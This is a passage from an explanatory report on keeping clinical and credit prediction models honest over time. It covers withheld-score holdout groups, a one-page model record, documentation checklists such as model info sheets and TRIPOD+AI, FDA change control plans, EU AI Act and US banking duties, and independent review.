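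Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The ASPRE score helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. The researchers imagined updating the score every five years in a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year, or 400,000 between updates. They estimated that the best size for the withheld group was 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6% of the pregnancies.

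A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how accuracy improves, gave a group size of 13,313 women. The difference hardly matters, because the expected number of cases over five years was 8,172 with the first method and 8,164 with the second. The researchers advise making the group slightly too large rather than too small, because the expected number of cases can rise quickly when the score has too little training data.

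These figures illustrate the method but shouldn't guide a real clinic. The researchers lacked the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves. The paper also states that aspirin lowers the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but its formula gives 37%.

The ethical objection is that women whose scores are withheld lose the benefit so that other women can have a better score. On the paper's figures, there would be between 15 and 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that every alternative also harms people. Withholding scores limits the harm to a few patients, whereas an outdated or naively retrained score gives everyone worse predictions. They argue that refusing to withhold scores can therefore be the less ethical choice. They accept that in some settings it is unacceptable for anyone to go without a score, and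 that people there must make do with a less accurate one.

The reply is a convincing argument against naive retraining, which leads to an average of 250 extra deteriorations a year at the hypothetical hospital, compared with about 50 from hiding a tenth of the alerts. It is less convincing against keeping the old model, which causes no extra deteriorations until it starts to go out of date.

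## Documentation, outside review and legal duties

Whoever retrains the invented hospital's model in three years may never have met the people who built it. They will need to know that the hospital hid a random tenth of its alerts, and which patients those alerts were about, but the model contains no record of this. Without written documentation, the obvious choice will be naive retraining, which means refitting the model on all recent patients.

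### A one-page record

A good record lets a stranger test each entry instead of taking it on trust. The hospital's might look like this, with the longer lists and logs attached:

| Item | Entry | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Deputy medical director; the on-call manager can switch the alerts off | Ring the on-call number on a Sunday night |
| Goal | Find ward patients who will soon become dangerously ill, early enough to help | Ask the nurses what they use the alerts for |
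| Proxy | Unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward; misses patients who nearly die while intensive care is full | Have doctors read a random sample of charts |
| Prediction time | 8:00 every day, for every ward patient | Look at the times in the prediction log |
| Inputs | 40, each with its event time and knowledge time; no billing codes from the current stay | Rebuild some rows from saved daily copies of the database |
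| Models tried | 20; the best had a measured AUC of 0.776 and an expected true AUC of 0.763 | Count the entries in the test-set log |
| Expected effect | Treatment halves flagged patients' risk, so precision falls from 20% to about 10% | Compare patients with hidden and shown alerts |
| Guardrails | Deaths; how ill patients are when they reach intensive care | Recalculate both from hospital records |
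| Rollback | Switch off if an alert names the wrong patient or deaths are clearly higher with alerts | Ask when staff last rehearsed it |
| Retraining | Train on unflagged patients and those with hidden alerts, not on patients whose alerts staff saw | Match the training rows to the prediction log |

People are most likely to leave out the entry on the expected effect, and they can't honestly write it later. If the hospital predicts before launch that precision will fall to 10%, precision of 20% a year later is a warning that the alerts aren't helping. Without that prediction, a manager can present either figure as a success.

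Scores also need a margin of error. In their study of civil war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan found that nine of the 12 papers with complete code and data gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One paper tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUC of 0.85. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with.

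When the hospital changes a threshold or an input, it should write a new version of the record and keep the old one, because anyone who later builds a model has to know which rules were in force when each patient was on the ward.

### What existing forms ask

Several standard forms cover part of this documentation. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets for scientific papers, with 21 questions about leakage.

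Researchers have also written three newer checklists. REFORMS covers scientific claims based on machine learning. TRIPOD+AI lists what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, and reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a study of such a model is likely to be biased.

| Form | Leakage | Feedback | Goodhart failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model info sheet | All 21 questions | Nothing | Nothing |
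| Model card | Little | Intended use only | Results by group, usually measured against the proxy |
| REFORMS | A section of its own | Little | Little |
| TRIPOD+AI | How and when researchers measured each input | Treatments that patients received | How researchers defined the outcome |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether inputs are available when the model is used | Whether people who judged the outcome knew the inputs | Whether the outcome was suitable |

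A researcher filling in the model info sheet has to argue that the test data was kept out of the training process, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population the claim is about. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, most papers in the field make none of these arguments, though many partly address the first by reporting a score on separate test data.

The sheet lets a researcher justify a whole group of features with one argument, which is practical for a model with hundreds of inputs. It is risky for hospital data, where one late field can go unnoticed among 39 good ones. For example, "all laboratory results" sounds legitimate even if the outside laboratory's results arrive two days late. For a system in use, it is safer to list each field's knowledge time than to argue for the group as a whole.

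TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI cover feedback much less. TRIPOD+AI's question about treatments concerns patients in the study, but the hospital needs to know how doctors will respond to its own alerts. PROBAST+AI's question about who judged the outcome would help catch false alarms that become recorded diagnoses, but not the hospital's main problem, in which the diagnoses are correct and treatment has changed them.

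None of the five forms includes a question about who would gain from a better score, or how much effort or risk it would take to get one dishonestly. Most of them are for studies, and researchers may not know who will use their model. A hospital that adopts one of these forms should add its own questions about feedback and gaming.

### Whether documentation prevents failures

The evidence for model info sheets is thin. Kapoor and Narayanan applied them to the four civil war papers in which they had found leakage, and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every error. But they already knew where the errors were. The original researchers, who believed their data were clean, might have confidently filled in the same sheets with wrong answers.

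To test the sheet fairly, a journal could ask a random half of its authors to fill it in, then have independent experts check everyone's code for leakage. If the sheet cut the share of flawed papers from 40% to 20%, the test would need about 80 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Checking the code of 160 papers would be feasible but a lot of work.

Kapoor and Narayanan also say that checklists have improved reporting in the few fields that adopted them. Better reporting helps because readers can challenge a method only if the paper describes it, but it is only an indirect sign of fewer failures. Written warnings don't work by themselves. In the billing-code review, 40% of the relevant studies used codes that the database's own documentation warned against.

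The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how it will update an AI medical device. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined how many devices had one. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers found 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of the 43, 72% reported all four of the elements the researchers looked for. The element most often missing was an assessment of the changes' impact.

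These figures describe what manufacturers made public, so some of the missing parts may exist in confidential files. They also don't measure whether the plans prevent harm, and there are too few plans to find out by comparing recalls of devices with and without one. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a study in which 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled. At that rate, about three of the 43 devices would have a recall, and halving the risk would prevent only one or two.

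The main reason to keep records is that some checks are impossible without them. Nobody can rebuild a point-in-time join if the hospital didn't record when each value became available, or separate hidden alerts from shown ones if it didn't record which alerts were assigned to each group.

### Duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in "high-risk" systems, which carry its heaviest duties and include many medical devices and systems that score people for credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale must remove or minimize the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

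This wording fits police software that learns every night from the patrols it directs, but it fits the invented hospital less well. The hospital's model doesn't learn between yearly refits, so a lawyer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The model's outputs can also cause trouble without being biased, because correct warnings spoil the training data when doctors act on them.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and their instructions for use to state their accuracy. A vendor that declared a precision of 20% would seem to have fallen short if successful treatment lowered the figure to 10%. It would do better to declare the precision expected without treatment and explain how the alerts should change it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify other legal difficulties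 with the article and interpret its robustness requirement as a demand for resilience against disruptions in performance. The article doesn't specify how to treat a drop in precision caused by effective alerts, which would be an unusual kind of disruption.

The European Commission's *Article 72* text, which covers monitoring after sale, requires the provider (usually the developer) to actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, the analysis includes the system's interaction with other AI systems, which would cover a sepsis model whose alerts distort the data for a model that predicts death. The provider must also write a monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

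The duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data from police forces. There are good reasons to protect such data, but an auditor would need patrol records to detect a runaway feedback loop in policing.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't name the chapter containing Article 72. But that article is meant to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so there will be little to check under it before those dates.

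A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. This gives a vendor selling to private hospitals a reason to sell early and then avoid large changes, even if the model has gone out of date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Retraining may also require a new assessment of whether the system complies with the EU AI Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires one unless the provider defined the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be. The hospital's retraining rule is specific enough to check, whereas "we will retrain as needed" would allow almost any change.

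Providers also have to keep a technical file, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents. Providers must document what the system optimises for, where the data came from, how people labelled them and why the chosen performance measures are appropriate. They must also include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. This covers much of the one-page record, and the requirement to justify the measures is a rare official prompt to think about proxies. But the list doesn't specifically require the knowledge time of each input or the scores of rejected models.

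### Duties in the United States

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan include three parts: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A 2025 version keeps the same parts. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. These are recommendations, so manufacturers may choose another approach that satisfies the law.

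The method should specify what triggers retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data. The manufacturer has to keep test data away from the people who train the model and set the success criteria in advance. It then compares the new version with both the original and the most recent previous version. If a change fails and can't be fixed, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

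*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers retrained Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the developers checked that performance had not worsened in subgroups.

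These rules work well against leakage and moving the target. They protect less well against feedback, because whether a model meets the criteria depends on the records used to test it. A plan that required a better Brier score on recent patients would have approved the invented hospital's naive refit, which stopped the alerts for its high-risk patients. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also explain how newer data will keep the tests representative of current care. At the hospital, current care includes the alerts, so the newest records are the most misleading unless the plan includes a holdout group of patients whose alerts staff never see.

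The guidance allows a manufacturer to test again if it finds that a failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when a server crashes during the test. But each new attempt gives a useless update another chance to pass by luck, so the record should include every attempt.

**Banks.** The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing a letter from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

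The guidance recommends starting with a clear statement of the model's purpose. It mentions testing on a later period than the training data, comparing predictions with real outcomes and monitoring the model in use. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Its one short paragraph on documentation says that adequate records help with continuity and fixing problems, but doesn't list what they should contain.

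The guidance doesn't discuss feedback loops or gaming. A bank could follow all of it and still compare predictions with outcomes only for the borrowers it accepted. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It would therefore not cover a language model that forecasts defaults from news reports, although such a model is especially hard to backtest.

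### What outside reviewers need

A reviewer who receives only the finished record can check whether it is complete and consistent, but not whether it is true. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point about their own info sheets, whose answers nobody can verify without the code, the data and the computing environment. At the hospital, a reviewer would need:

- the prediction log, with the inputs as the model received them
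- database copies that show when each value arrived
- the test-set log, including the models that the builders rejected
- the list of alerts hidden at random, and the code that chose them
- permission to interview nurses and doctors without their managers present

The reviewer should randomly choose which rows to inspect, because a vendor who picks the sample can leave out the rows with errors.

Patient privacy is a serious objection to sharing these records, so the reviewer can work on the hospital's computers and leave with only the results. Vendors also worry about revealing trade secrets and publishing details that help people game the system. The reviewer can withhold the test cases and the exact threshold while still reporting how well the system works.

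Freedom to publish matters because a vendor with a veto can suppress unfavorable results. Suppose ten hospitals test the same model and get AUCs that average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the vendor allows only the five best results to be published, the published average will be about 0.74, even though every published study is honest. A fair contract would give the vendor a month to point out factual errors but no power to block the report.

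Under the European Union's amending law, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order a company to provide access to its systems, explain them, and preserve data and documents. It can also appoint independent experts and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse an inspection. But these powers cover only certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company group and those within very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities would normally supervise the hospital's model.

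An expert appointed by the AI Office also probably couldn't use the data it collects for an independent study, because the Office may use that data only for the purposes of the Act. The Office must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and the main findings. The public therefore learns about systems that break the rules, but less about lawful systems that don't work.

### Forms that are complete only on paper

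A checklist is also a measure that people are under pressure to improve. If approval depends on a completed form, builders will complete it, and the easiest way to answer "Have you checked for leakage?" is to write "yes". A builder who writes this may believe it is true.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that wrong answers on an info sheet could falsely reassure reviewers, but they argue that a precise claim is easier to challenge than no claim at all. Their argument holds if someone does challenge the claim. They also concede that subtle leaks could still get through in a field where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning.

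Answers are harder to fake when they must be a number or a file. "How many hours after the event does each input arrive?" takes more work to answer falsely than "Are all inputs available?", and the reviewer can check the answer against the database. The form should also accept "we don't know", because the hospital will get guesses if a blank delays approval and a guess does not.

Longer forms aren't necessarily better. A builder who has to answer 100 questions has less time for the three or four that matter for a particular system, and a reviewer is more likely to skim. The hospital could keep the record to one page and have the reviewer choose two entries each year to investigate thoroughly, without saying in advance which ones.

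A hospital group could also test its reviewers by adding ten known errors to copies of old records, such as a feature dated before it was stored, and sending them through the normal review. If the reviewers find only four, they are probably missing many real errors too. This is a rough estimate, since finding four of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The errors should vary from year to year, or reviewers will learn to find the planted ones.
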